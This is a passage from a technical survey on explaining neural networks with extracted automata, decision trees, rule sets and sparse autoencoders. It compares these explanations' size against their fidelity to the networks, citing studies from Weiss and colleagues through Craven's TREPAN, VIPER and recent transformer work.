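| ) | no | no |

The three rows are all different, so the next automaton has three states: outside the brackets, inside them, and a dead state for strings that no continuation can balance. It handles brackets nested to depth 1. The next counterexample, "(())", adds a fourth state and a second level of nesting. Weiss and colleagues used strings that also contained the letters a to z, but their first two counterexamples from the GRU were the same as the two here, and each later one added another level.

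Every pair of rows differs in an answer that the network gave, so any automaton that matches the network on all strings needs at least as many states as L* has found. Cell-cutting does not guarantee this, because a bad choice of cells can add states that the network's behaviour does not require.

The equivalence query is the difficult step, because nobody can compare a network and an automaton on infinitely many strings. Random testing works badly when the two nearly agree. Weiss and colleagues instead built a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's state space into cells, and explored it in parallel with the one from L*. The whole state space starts as a single cell.

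Whenever the two automata disagree about a string, the procedure checks the string against the network. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, two network states that behave differently share a cell, and the procedure splits that cell. The first split cuts along the ten numbers that differ most, which makes up to 1,024 cells, and each later split adds one. When the two automata no longer disagree, the procedure accepts the L* automaton. Their agreement does not prove that it matches the network, because both automata may make the same mistake.

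### What the extracted automata cost

With a time limit of 30 seconds, L* extracted automata from nine GRUs that had learned random 10-state languages. Eight of the automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, they agreed with the networks more than 99.8% of the time, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. For LSTMs with 500 units per layer, the automata had 9 or 10 states and agreed with the networks only 92–94% of the time on average.

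The number of states can rise steeply when a network has not quite learned the intended language. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. L* found the intended seven-state automaton in under ten seconds. About a minute and a half later, the procedure found that the network also accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. It then found more such errors, and the automaton had 118 states when time ran out after 400 seconds.

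The 7-state and 118-state automata both agree with the network on every training string, so both have 100% measured fidelity on that data. The larger automaton's 111 extra states describe the network's behavior on strings outside that data. L* adds a state only when there is evidence for it, so an exact automaton for this network needs at least 118 states.

The method failed on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, although this network too had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The procedure soon found a string, "25.net", that the network wrongly accepted. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspected that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

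This is plausible for an exact match, but not for an approximate one. An automaton of about a dozen states can check the intended address format, and it agrees with the network on all 42,000 strings because the network classified all of them correctly. L* did not find this automaton because it does not search for the smallest one within a given error. It corrects each counterexample in turn, however rare, and an unfinished automaton can have a higher error than a much smaller one.

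Measuring the error of an automaton is also hard. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether an RNN and an automaton assign the same probability to every string. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which lets the RNN store unlimited information in the digits of one number and so imitate any computer program. Even approximating the largest difference between the two probabilities over a finite set of strings is NP-hard, and Marzouk and de la Higuera note that this result extends to networks with limited precision, which all real networks have. In practice, people measure agreement on samples, which has the weakness seen with the LSTM for digits.

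### Fewer states after longer training

A network's training also affects how easily one can find a small automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis start from the largest automaton that makes sense, a tree with a separate state for every prefix of every sample string. This tree classifies the sample correctly but rejects every valid string outside the sample. They then merge two states that both accept or both reject, provided the network's state vectors for them point in nearly the same direction.

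The similarity required to merge states also trades size against error. For the language of repeated "ab", a loose threshold merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold left a correct automaton with many redundant states, which a standard algorithm then reduced to the minimum of two.

Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on the Tomita languages, seven simple languages over a two-letter alphabet that researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1980s. With 300 sample strings, they recovered the correct automaton every time for six of the languages and in three of five attempts for the seventh.

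All the networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more. One of the languages contains the strings in which the number of a's and the number of b's leave the same remainder when divided by three. A correct automaton for this language required far fewer sample strings after 20 passes than after two. For six of the languages, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued, with occasional sharp rises.

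The network's answers on held-out strings stayed equally good throughout, so the shortest automaton for them did not change. But the network came to use fewer distinct groups of activations for what is logically one state. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that growing parameters push the numbers in the state towards −1 or +1, which leaves fewer possible combinations. An automaton read off the network's internal states can therefore be larger than the task requires just because training stopped early.

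### Brackets and exponential growth

For one type of bracket, an automaton only has to remember the current depth. Nesting up to depth D takes D + 2 states: one for each depth from 0 to D, and the dead state. In their bracket experiment, Weiss and colleagues compared their way of finding counterexamples with random testing, with 400 seconds for each run. The automata reached different depths, which gives a few points on a size–error curve:

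| Network and source of counterexamples | Depth reached | States for that depth | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, random testing | 2 | 4 | 87.12% |
| LSTM, random testing | 3 | 5 | 94.19% |
| GRU, comparison with cells | 8 | 10 | 99.98% |
| LSTM, comparison with cells | 8 | 10 | 99.98% |

The agreement figures are for the training strings, which had brackets nested up to depth 11. Few of these strings can have gone deeper than 8, since agreement would otherwise have been lower. The second-to-last counterexample from the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, and the next automaton was no longer a clean bracket checker.

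With two types of bracket, such as "(" and "[", the automaton must also track the type of each open bracket. There are 2ⁱ possibilities at depth i, so depths 0 to D need 2^(D+1) − 1 states, and the dead state brings the total to 2^(D+1). A maximum depth of 8 needs 512 states, compared with 10 for one type of bracket, and a maximum depth of 20 needs about two million.

*On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) reports a result by John Hewitt and colleagues that an RNN can handle b types of bracket to depth D with a number of units proportional to D·log b. The RNN can store each open bracket in a few units of its own, whereas an automaton needs a separate state for every combination of open brackets. A short program can also do the job at any depth, by adding each opening bracket to the end of a list and removing it when the matching one arrives.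 The 512 states therefore result from describing this behaviour as a table of states.

The same growth occurs when a model has to remember recent words. In an example from Svete and colleagues, a model that predicts each symbol from the previous n − 1 symbols has k^(n−1) states for an alphabet of size k. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an automaton that remembers the last two tokens has 2.5 billion states, and one that remembers the last three has about 10¹⁴. Some of these states would merge, but only if the model treated many words alike in every context.

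### Weighted automata

A language model outputs probabilities, which an automaton that only accepts or rejects cannot reproduce. A weighted automaton can. Instead of being in one state at a time, it has a number for every state, and each symbol has a matrix that turns the current list of numbers into the next one. For a string w₁w₂…wₘ the output is

f(w) = α₀ᵀ · M_{w₁} · M_{w₂} · … · M_{wₘ} · α_∞

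where α₀ holds the initial weights, α_∞ the final ones, and M_σ is the matrix for the symbol σ.

The smallest number of states a weighted automaton needs to compute f is the rank of a table called the Hankel matrix, which is the largest number of linearly independent rows. The table has a row for every beginning u and a column for every ending v, and each entry is f(uv), the output for the whole string. If an automaton with r states computes f, each entry is the product of a row of r numbers that depends only on u and a column of r numbers that depends only on v, so the rank is at most r. Conversely, by a theorem from the 1970s, if the rank is r, some weighted automaton with r states computes f exactly.

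L* fills in a table of the same kind, but an ordinary automaton needs a state for every distinct row, and there can be far more distinct rows than the rank. A function that counts the a's in a string has rank 2 but infinitely many distinct rows, one for each count. With two types of bracket, weights hardly reduce the number of states. Each sequence of open brackets has an ending that closes it and no other sequence, so none of their rows is a linear combination of the others. At depth 8 the rank is 511, and a weighted automaton needs only one state fewer than an ordinary one because it can omit the dead state.

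In *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018) used this theorem to approximate RNNs. They chose several hundred beginnings and endings and ran the network on every combination to fill in that part of the table. They then used the singular value decomposition to find the closest table of a chosen rank r, and computed an automaton with r states from it. The procedure doesn't use the network's internals, so it aims only at behavioural faithfulness.

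They tried ranks from 1 to 100 on networks trained on 48 synthetic tasks and two real datasets, one of English verbs and one of fuel consumption in trucks. They measured error by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the test strings higher probability. On the three tasks whose full curves they plotted, error fell quickly and was close to its minimum at about 25 states. For the truck data, perplexity was above 20 with one state and fell unevenly towards 1.25, the best possible value, as states were added.

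The automaton can be smaller than the process that generated the data. For one task, a machine with 69 states produced the strings, and a weighted automaton with 11 states predicted them as well as the network did. The automata fitted two of the 48 tasks badly. On the worse of the two, the best automaton had rank 16 and a perplexity 2.7 times the network's, and no larger automaton up to rank 100 did better. Using a larger part of the Hankel matrix improved the results for the English verbs, so some of the remaining error may come from using too small a part of the matrix and not from the number of states.

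An automaton can nearly match a network's perplexity and still make different predictions. On one task, the best automaton came within 0.2% of the network's perplexity but scored only 0.57 on a measure of how well its five most likely next symbols matched the network's, where 1 is a perfect match. It also gave negative "probabilities" to 41% of the test strings. These negative values barely affect perplexity as Ayache and colleagues computed it, because it weights each string by its probability and these strings were very unlikely.

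The number of states also understates the size of a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton with s states and k symbols contains k·s² + 2s numbers, or 5,050 for 25 states and 8 symbols. For each symbol it reads, an ordinary automaton uses one table entry, so a person can trace its steps by hand, while a weighted automaton uses a whole matrix. Ayache and colleagues acknowledge that larger weighted automata are hard to read and suggest choosing a low rank when readability matters more than accuracy.

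### Transformers

A transformer can look back at any earlier token instead of keeping a running state, so an equivalent automaton can be far larger than the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for every n there is a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose smallest equivalent automaton has at least about 2^(2ⁿ) states.

The construction makes the transformer check a very long calculation. The input consists of rows of 2ⁿ cells. Each cell contains a symbol and the cell's address in the row, written in n binary digits. Each row is meant to record one step of a simple machine that counts upward on a tape of 2ⁿ binary digits, from all zeros to all ones. The transformer accepts the input only if the whole record is correct.

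The transformer can check every cell with a few attention operations. One reads the previous cell and verifies that the address has increased by one and that the neighbouring symbols fit together. Another finds the most recent cell with the same address, which is directly above in the previous row, and verifies that its symbol fits too. Comparing two addresses involves only n digits, so the transformer can stay small.

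Counting to the end takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows, so every string the transformer accepts has at least that many symbols. But an automaton with s states that accepts at least one string must accept one with fewer than s symbols, because a longer path visits some state twice and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter accepted string. An automaton that accepts the same strings as the transformer therefore needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is 65,536 at n = 4 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at n = 6. The automaton has to store a whole row in its state to check the next one, while the transformer can attend to the earlier row directly.

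The theorem has little bearing on approximate explanations. At n = 6, the transformer rejects every string with fewer than 10¹⁹ symbols, so a one-state automaton that rejects everything has zero error on any text anyone could feed the transformer. The doubly exponential number of states is needed only to match the transformer on impossibly long strings.

Bergsträßer and colleagues chose the parameters of these transformers by hand, and they describe whether training can find such compact solutions as an open question with mixed evidence. They also use an idealised form of attention in which each head attends to exactly one position, and leave the usual softmax attention, which averages over many positions, to future work. Their verification result also describes the worst case, in which deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings takes memory that grows exponentially with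 their size.

Automata extracted from small trained transformers have been much smaller. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained one-layer transformers on simple languages over two symbols. They then used the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract Moore machines, which are automata that give an output label for each state instead of only accepting or rejecting. They treated the activations just before the output as the network's state. They recovered the intended machine wherever the transformer had learned the language.

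The method also showed that transformers trained only on valid strings did not learn the dead state, which those strings never reach. For two of the languages, the extracted machines had fewer states than the intended ones and matched the transformers perfectly on the test strings.

The exception was parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which a two-state automaton can answer. The transformers failed on strings longer than those in training. Extraction still returned the correct parity automaton in two of three runs. Across all three runs, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only about half the time near the end of long strings. The equivalence check tests short strings first, and the transformers were right on those. Extracting a small, familiar automaton is therefore not by itself evidence that the network works that way.

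It is also less clear that an automaton describes an internal process in a transformer than in an RNN. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first imitate the transformer with a machine that has a continuous state, then extract an automaton from that machine. They acknowledge that the transformer does not step from one state to the next, so these transitions are a simulation. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton describes the intermediate machine rather than the transformer, and they work directly from the transformer's activations. But they also get their states by running the transformer on each string as a whole.

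In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (October 2026) extended the Hankel method to one-layer transformers. They first rewrote attention, which is a weighted average over earlier tokens, as a recurrent calculation that keeps two running totals, one of the weighted values and one of the weights. They then filled in a Hankel matrix for all strings up to a chosen length and approximated it with a low-rank matrix. The resulting automaton's error on any string within that length is at most the approximation error times a factor that grows polynomially with the length, the alphabet size and the rank. For longer strings, the guarantee depends on those strings being improbable.

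A simple attention head that gives every token equal weight can compute the share of a's in a string, but no finite weighted automaton can compute this function exactly. For strings with one a followed only by b's, the share is 1 divided by the length, and the resulting Hankel matrix has full rank at any size. A small automaton can still come close. For a ten-by-ten Hankel matrix, the best rank-1 approximation has an error of at most 0.34 in any entry. At ranks 2, 3 and 4 the limits are 0.036, 0.0025 and 0.00013, so each additional state reduces this limit by a factor of about ten or more.

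The obstacle for language models is the size of the table. It has a row and a column for every string up to the chosen length, so the number of entries grows exponentially with that length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, strings of at most two tokens already give about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues mention sampling to reduce the computation, but they have not run the method on real transformers.

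## Rules and decision trees

Finite automata suit networks that read a string of symbols. Many other networks take a fixed list of features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and researchers often explain these networks with decision trees or if-then rules. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is one rule, so a tree with 20 leaves is also a set of 20 rules.

### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

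A program that learns a decision tree normally starts from examples with their correct answers. It finds the test that best separates the answers, splits the examples by that test, and repeats this on each part. To explain a network, researchers run the same program with the network's answers in place of the correct ones, so the tree imitates the network, including its mistakes.

A decision tree soon runs short of examples as it grows. If 400 patients pass through five even splits, only about 12 remain on each branch, which is too few to choose the next test well. But a network can classify any input, including ones nobody has recorded. Craven and Shavlik used this ability in TREPAN, an algorithm they described in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

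Suppose a branch covers patients over 60 with high blood pressure. TREPAN generates more such patients by drawing random values for each feature, with about the same frequencies as in the training data, and runs the network on them. It uses at least 1,000 real and generated cases to choose each test. TREPAN first expands the branches that contribute most to the disagreement between the tree and the network. It estimates a branch's contribution by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 20% of inputs reach a branch and the two disagree on 30% of them, the branch scores 0.06. TREPAN expands it before a branch that 5% of inputs reach with disagreement on half of them, which scores 0.025. The tree stops growing when the network gives nearly all the cases in each branch the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit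 set by the user.

TREPAN can also use m-of-n tests, which are true if at least m of n conditions hold. The test "at least two of smoker, over 60, and high cholesterol" replaces three separate pairs of conditions. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, with or without raising m.

Trees with at most 15 tests had a fidelity on held-out examples of 94.1% for networks that diagnosed heart disease and 95.9% for networks that predicted the party of members of Congress from their votes. Fidelity was 92.4% for networks that recognised protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for networks that recognised promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

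Craven and Shavlik measure a tree's size by its number of tests and by the total number of conditions in those tests. The promoter trees averaged 9.2 tests and 23.8 conditions. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a later version of TREPAN and a limit of 31 tests. Fidelity rose 3.4 points to 89.1%. The new trees averaged 11.7 tests, only 2.5 more than before, but 105.5 conditions, more than four times as many. Each condition specifies one of 57 positions and one of four DNA letters, which takes about 7.8 bits, so the conditions grew from roughly 190 to 830 bits. The networks in the later experiment averaged 2,277 parameters, or about 73,000 bits at 32 bits each.

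TREPAN's original version draws each feature independently, so it can generate implausible patients. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead model the training data as a mixture of clusters and draw new inputs from the part of that mixture that satisfies the tests on the branch. On 12 benchmarks, their trees matched the original models better than trees fitted by CART, a standard program that adds no new inputs. The gains were often small. For a network that classified breast tumours, for example, fidelity rose from 0.949 with CART to 0.956, on a scale from 0 to 1.

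They also prove that with enough samples the extracted tree approaches the one the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree still only approximates the network and isn't necessarily the best tree of its size. In practice, the extracted trees varied a good deal between runs. Two trees extracted from the same model shared on average 52% of their nodes with 2,000 samples per test and 67% with 20,000.

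### Agreement with the network and agreement with the truth

A fidelity figure means little without a baseline. If a network is right 94% of the time, the correct answers themselves match it 94% of the time, and they explain none of its errors. Craven's results allow this comparison:

| Task | Match between the correct answers and the network | Match between the tree and the network |
|---|---|---|
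| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 96.0% |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 96.8% |

The trees for heart disease and telephone faults clearly reproduce many of the networks' mistakes. For promoters, the correct answers match the networks' predictions slightly better than the trees do, so the 89.1% is not evidence that the trees learned anything particular to the networks. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts lists of rules, addresses this problem by also reporting fidelity on only the test cases the network got wrong.

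A network that usually gives the same answer creates a similar problem. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves chose the same switching action as the network in 78.3% of test states. One leaf covered 89.6% of the samples. If that share also holds for the test states, always giving that leaf's answer would achieve at least 68% fidelity, and the other 99 leaves would add at most about ten points. A larger explanation is also not always more faithful. A forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes had a fidelity of only 63.3%.

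High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear formula closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs, but predicted the actual costs less well.

### Trees that replace a controller

When a network controls something, its outputs affect its later inputs. A tree trained only on the situations the network gets into therefore has no guidance after its first mistake. The DAGGER algorithm lets the tree take control, records what the network would have done in each resulting situation, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree, repeating the process many times.

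Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on this with an algorithm called VIPER. VIPER gives each situation a weight equal to the difference in expected reward between the network's choice and the worst possible action. In the video game Pong, almost any move will do while the ball is far away, so VIPER spends few nodes on those moments. The smallest trees that reached a given score in Pong, where the maximum is 21, were:

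| Score | Nodes with DAGGER | Nodes with VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 31 |
| 20 | 3,459 | 127 |
| 21 | 7,967 | 769 |

Gaining the last point makes the VIPER tree six times as large. These sizes are upper limits, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance. They also leave out a separate step that extracted seven numbers, such as the position of the ball, from the screen image. The trees received these numbers, while the network worked from the pixels.

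Controlling more complex movement takes larger trees. For a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, VIPER's tree needed 9,757 nodes to earn a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned about as much as the networks in most tasks, but much less in HalfCheetah and a similar walking task.

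Reward and fidelity are different measures. A tree can earn the maximum reward while often choosing different actions from the network, if those choices do not affect the score.

### Fidelity at different sizes

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, measured both the fidelity and the reward of VIPER's trees. They increased the maximum depth until neither measure improved. The trees reached this point at depth 8 for balancing a pole on a moving cart, and at depths between 12 and 30 for four other tasks.

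Farooq and Iqbal (2026) provide a more recent curve in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They fitted trees to networks that steer teams of drones as they search a 20-by-20 grid for targets and exchange messages.

| Network | Size of tree | Fidelity on test inputs | Does the curve flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones (Farooq and Iqbal) | depth 10 | 91.2% | |
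| | depth 12 | 95.4% | |
| | depth 15, about 1,801 leaves | 97.9% | |
| | depth 20, about 4,201 leaves | 98.3% | yes, near 98% |
| Exchange rates (Craven) | 1 test | about 80% | |
| | 31 tests | about 80% | yes, from the first test |
| Stress in English words (Craven) | 26 tests on average | 91.0% | no, still rising at 31 tests |
| Pole on a cart (Vasic and colleagues) | depth 6 | 97% | yes, no gain beyond depth 8 |

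For the drones, increasing the depth from 15 to 20 multiplied the number of leaves by 2.3 and lowered the error from 2.1% to 1.7%. If those two points lay on a power law, its exponent would be about 0.25, and halving the error would take 16 times as many leaves. This estimate is very uncertain because fidelity at depth 15 varied by about 1.2 points between runs. The small improvement may also reflect the amount of data. All the trees were trained on 100,000 examples, or about 24 per leaf at depth 20, without generating extra examples as TREPAN does.

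The exchange-rate curve is flat for a different reason. The network predicted how much the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark the next day, but the tree predicted only the direction. Many of the network's predictions were so close to zero that a tiny change would reverse their direction. Simulated trading on the tree's predictions gave nearly the same profits over time as trading on the network's. Craven found the same pattern in a network that controlled elevators. A tree with four tests agreed with the network about 90% of the time, and they disagreed mostly when the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally.

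A small error rate can also add up over many steps. A drone mission lasts up to 200 steps, so a tree with 97.9% fidelity differs from the network about four times in a full-length mission. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's collision risk is at most the tree's risk plus the number of steps times the error rate. Here that bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which is above 1 and therefore places no limit on a probability. Since the tree's risk was 0.3%, using this bound to prove that the network stays below the 1% limit would require a fidelity of at least 99.9965%. In simulations, drones controlled by the networks collided in only 0.2% of missions. Only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred when drones were close to each other.

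### Agreement on shifted inputs

All the figures in the table come from test inputs that resemble the training inputs. The tree for the elevator network is one of the few that researchers have also tested on different inputs. Its training data came from a simulated building where people only travelled down. Its fidelity was 89.4% on new data of the same kind and did not fall when the traffic changed: it was 90.8% when people also travelled up, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic.

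Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the opposite for transformers trained on balanced brackets and code completion. Their explanations were copies of the transformers with compressed or clustered activations, rather than trees. The copies matched the transformers well on familiar inputs but less well on inputs that required generalisation. Sometimes a copy failed where the transformer generalised correctly, and sometimes it generalised better than the transformer, which also makes it a misleading explanation.

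A tree with simple thresholds gives a constant answer beyond its outermost thresholds. If it learned from patients aged 20 to 80, it treats someone aged 110 like someone aged 80, even if the network treats them differently.

A tree can also fail on rare inputs within the normal range. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong that played perfectly in 50 test games. An automatic solver checked every possible start and found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The network did not fail from that start. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses.

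### The language of the explanation

How large an explanation must be depends heavily on which tests it may contain. For example, a network that receives 21 binary inputs and outputs yes if most of them are 1 can be described by a one-line m-of-n rule, "at least 11 of these 21 inputs are 1". Specifying which inputs the rule counts takes 21 bits, and specifying the threshold takes about 4.4 more.

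Suppose the explanation has to be a list of conjunctions, each of the form "bits 1, 4, 5, ... are all 1", and the answer is yes if any of them holds. An input with exactly 11 ones needs a conjunction that mentions all 11, or the conjunction would also accept an input with only ten ones. Each set of 11 bits therefore needs its own conjunction, and there are 352,716 such sets. Listing them takes about 6.5 million bits, roughly three times as many as a table of the answers to all 2,097,152 inputs.

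A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 705,432 leaves for the same function, and approximation helps only moderately. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree that outputs the value of a single bit has 59% fidelity. A tree that outputs the majority value of the first 11 bits has 924 leaves and 77% fidelity.

Parity is harder still for trees. The parity of 20 bits depends on every bit, so an exact tree needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. A leaf that doesn't test every bit is right half the time. To reach 90% fidelity, a tree must therefore test all 20 bits for 80% of the inputs, which takes about 839,000 leaves. Fidelity rises linearly with the number of leaves, from 50% with one leaf to 100% with about a million, so a small tree does little better than chance.

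But a two-state automaton computes parity exactly and takes 6 bits in the code used for automata above. A tree with m-of-n tests needs at most 20 tests, since parity depends only on the number of ones. TREPAN would not find that tree, because it starts from the best single condition, and no single bit gives any information about parity. TREPAN also does not let the same feature appear in several m-of-n tests along a path. The method of Bastani, Kim and Bastani stops splitting when no test helps, so with perfect sampling it would return a single leaf.

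These functions are extreme cases, but the same thing happens when the boundary between two answers is a slanted line. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate the line with a staircase. Vasic and colleagues describe a square grid where the correct move depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. To be exact, such a tree needs 9 nodes for a 5-by-5 grid and 21 for a 10-by-10 grid. A tree that can test a weighted sum of the two coordinates needs 3 nodes for a grid of any size. In the cart-pole task, the most faithful VIPER tree had depth 6 and 97% fidelity, while a single weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning rate had over 99%.

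*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of trees fitted to a small region around one input levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. Trees with gradual splits remained more faithful to these deeper networks.

Adding features also changes the language of the explanation. When the drone trees could test only the 14 numbers that each drone observes, their fidelity at depth 15 was 78.2%. It rose to 97.9% after Farooq and Iqbal added features such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours within range. Computing these features is part of the explanation, but the leaf count does not include it. A few of the features rely on a table of 2,560 entries that Farooq and Iqbal copied from part of the trained network.

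### Exact conversion

Some networks are equivalent to a decision tree. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which of these sums are positive, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022), Caglar Aytekin converts such a network into a tree that tests the units in order. Each node tests whether a weighted sum of the network's inputs is positive, with weights that depend on the results of earlier tests. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the output.

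The tree has at most one leaf for each combination of units that can be on together. With n units, that is at most 2ⁿ leaves, or 16 for four units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Many combinations are impossible when the network has few inputs. A single layer of 100 units divides the space of two inputs into at most 5,051 regions, and the space of ten inputs into at most about 19 trillion. In Aytekin's tiny examples, a network with 13 parameters became a tree with 14, and one with 15 became a tree with 39.

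This tree has perfect fidelity and is internally faithful, since every test corresponds to a unit in the network, but it is unreadable for any network of practical size. Following one input through a network with 100 units takes up to 100 tests, and each test can involve every input feature with its own weight. When the features are pixels, even a single test has no obvious meaning.

A forest, which combines the votes of many trees, can also be rewritten as a single tree that gives the same output on every possible input. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to find the smallest such tree, and proved that even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard. In their experiments on six datasets, each forest had ten trees of depth at most three, and the average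 total number of leaves per forest ranged from 43 to 61 across datasets. The smallest equivalent tree had 12 leaves for a dataset about pulsars and 890 for one about breast cancer. The single tree could leave out a lot of repetition in the pulsar forest, but it needed separate branches for the combinations of different tests in the breast cancer forest.

### Rules for language models

A decision tree can describe a language model used only to classify texts. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adapts TREPAN to classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer, in a study of gender bias. The algorithm calculates how many examples it needs to keep the tree's error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as those examples.

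Next-token prediction is much harder to cover with rules. Timothy Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) tried using rules that predict whatever most often followed certain recent tokens in the training data. Some rules use all of the last few tokens and others ignore some of them. Agreement with the transformer rose as the rule set grew to cover longer contexts. The largest set matched the transformer's most likely next token 79% of the time for simple children's stories and 68% of the time for Wikipedia.

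These figures make the rules look better than they are, for two reasons. First, Nguyen selected the rule for each text that came closest to the transformer's prediction, which requires running the transformer. A usable explanation would also need a way to select the rule without doing so. Second, each rule takes only a line to state, but applying it requires a table of how often each sequence of tokens occurred in the training data.

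A more recent approach writes rules for individual features inside the model instead of describing its whole output. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Dan Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers. If the current word is "speaks" and a Canadian city appeared earlier, a typical rule might activate a feature that promotes the word "English". An absence rule would turn the feature off if the city was Montreal.

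About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most features well. In an early layer, over a quarter of the features already involved absence rules, which people easily miss when they look only at texts that activate a feature. A hundred rules is manageable for one feature, but 25,000 features would need 2.5 million rules, which would cover only the attention outputs of one layer.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies stricter tests to rules for another kind of network, which makes predictions for new tables of data. To pass, a rule's probabilities must have an average correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's across 49 datasets, and its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's. The researchers also intervene on parts of the network the rule does not mention, for example by making attention uniform in all layers except the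 one the rule describes. This exposes rules that match the model's outputs but omit parts of the network that those outputs depend on.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, because one could use the explanation instead. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether the explanation is right in their case. For high-stakes decisions such as bail, Rudin recommends building an interpretable model from the start.

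The work on VIPER partly follows this reasoning, since it proposes running the tree in place of the network. The tree is easier to check. It took under three seconds to measure how far one could alter a position in Pong without changing the tree's move. For a network that played the same game, a leading verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

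Two descriptions of the same function can be useful for different purposes. The rule "at least 11 of these 21" is easier to read than the equivalent list of 352,716 conjunctions. Aytekin's tree lists the regions where a network behaves linearly, but the network is far more compact. So a perfectly faithful explanation could be useful for study even if the network were still better to run.

A network may also be necessary to find the explanation. In all six of Craven's classification tasks, trees extracted from networks were more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, built directly from the data. The extracted trees were still 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the networks.

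## Sparse autoencoders and reconstruction error

Trees and rule lists usually describe the answers a network gives. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations the network computes while producing an answer, so its error measures internal faithfulness. A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that a network represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across all the numbers, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the few concepts present in the text. A network can have far more directions than numbers because it uses only a few directions at once.

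### Architecture and loss

Let x be an activation of d numbers. An autoencoder with n latents computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and multiplying it by x − b, where b is a constant offset, gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec has d numbers and is one latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the k active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's score, plus b. Training adjusts both matrices and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

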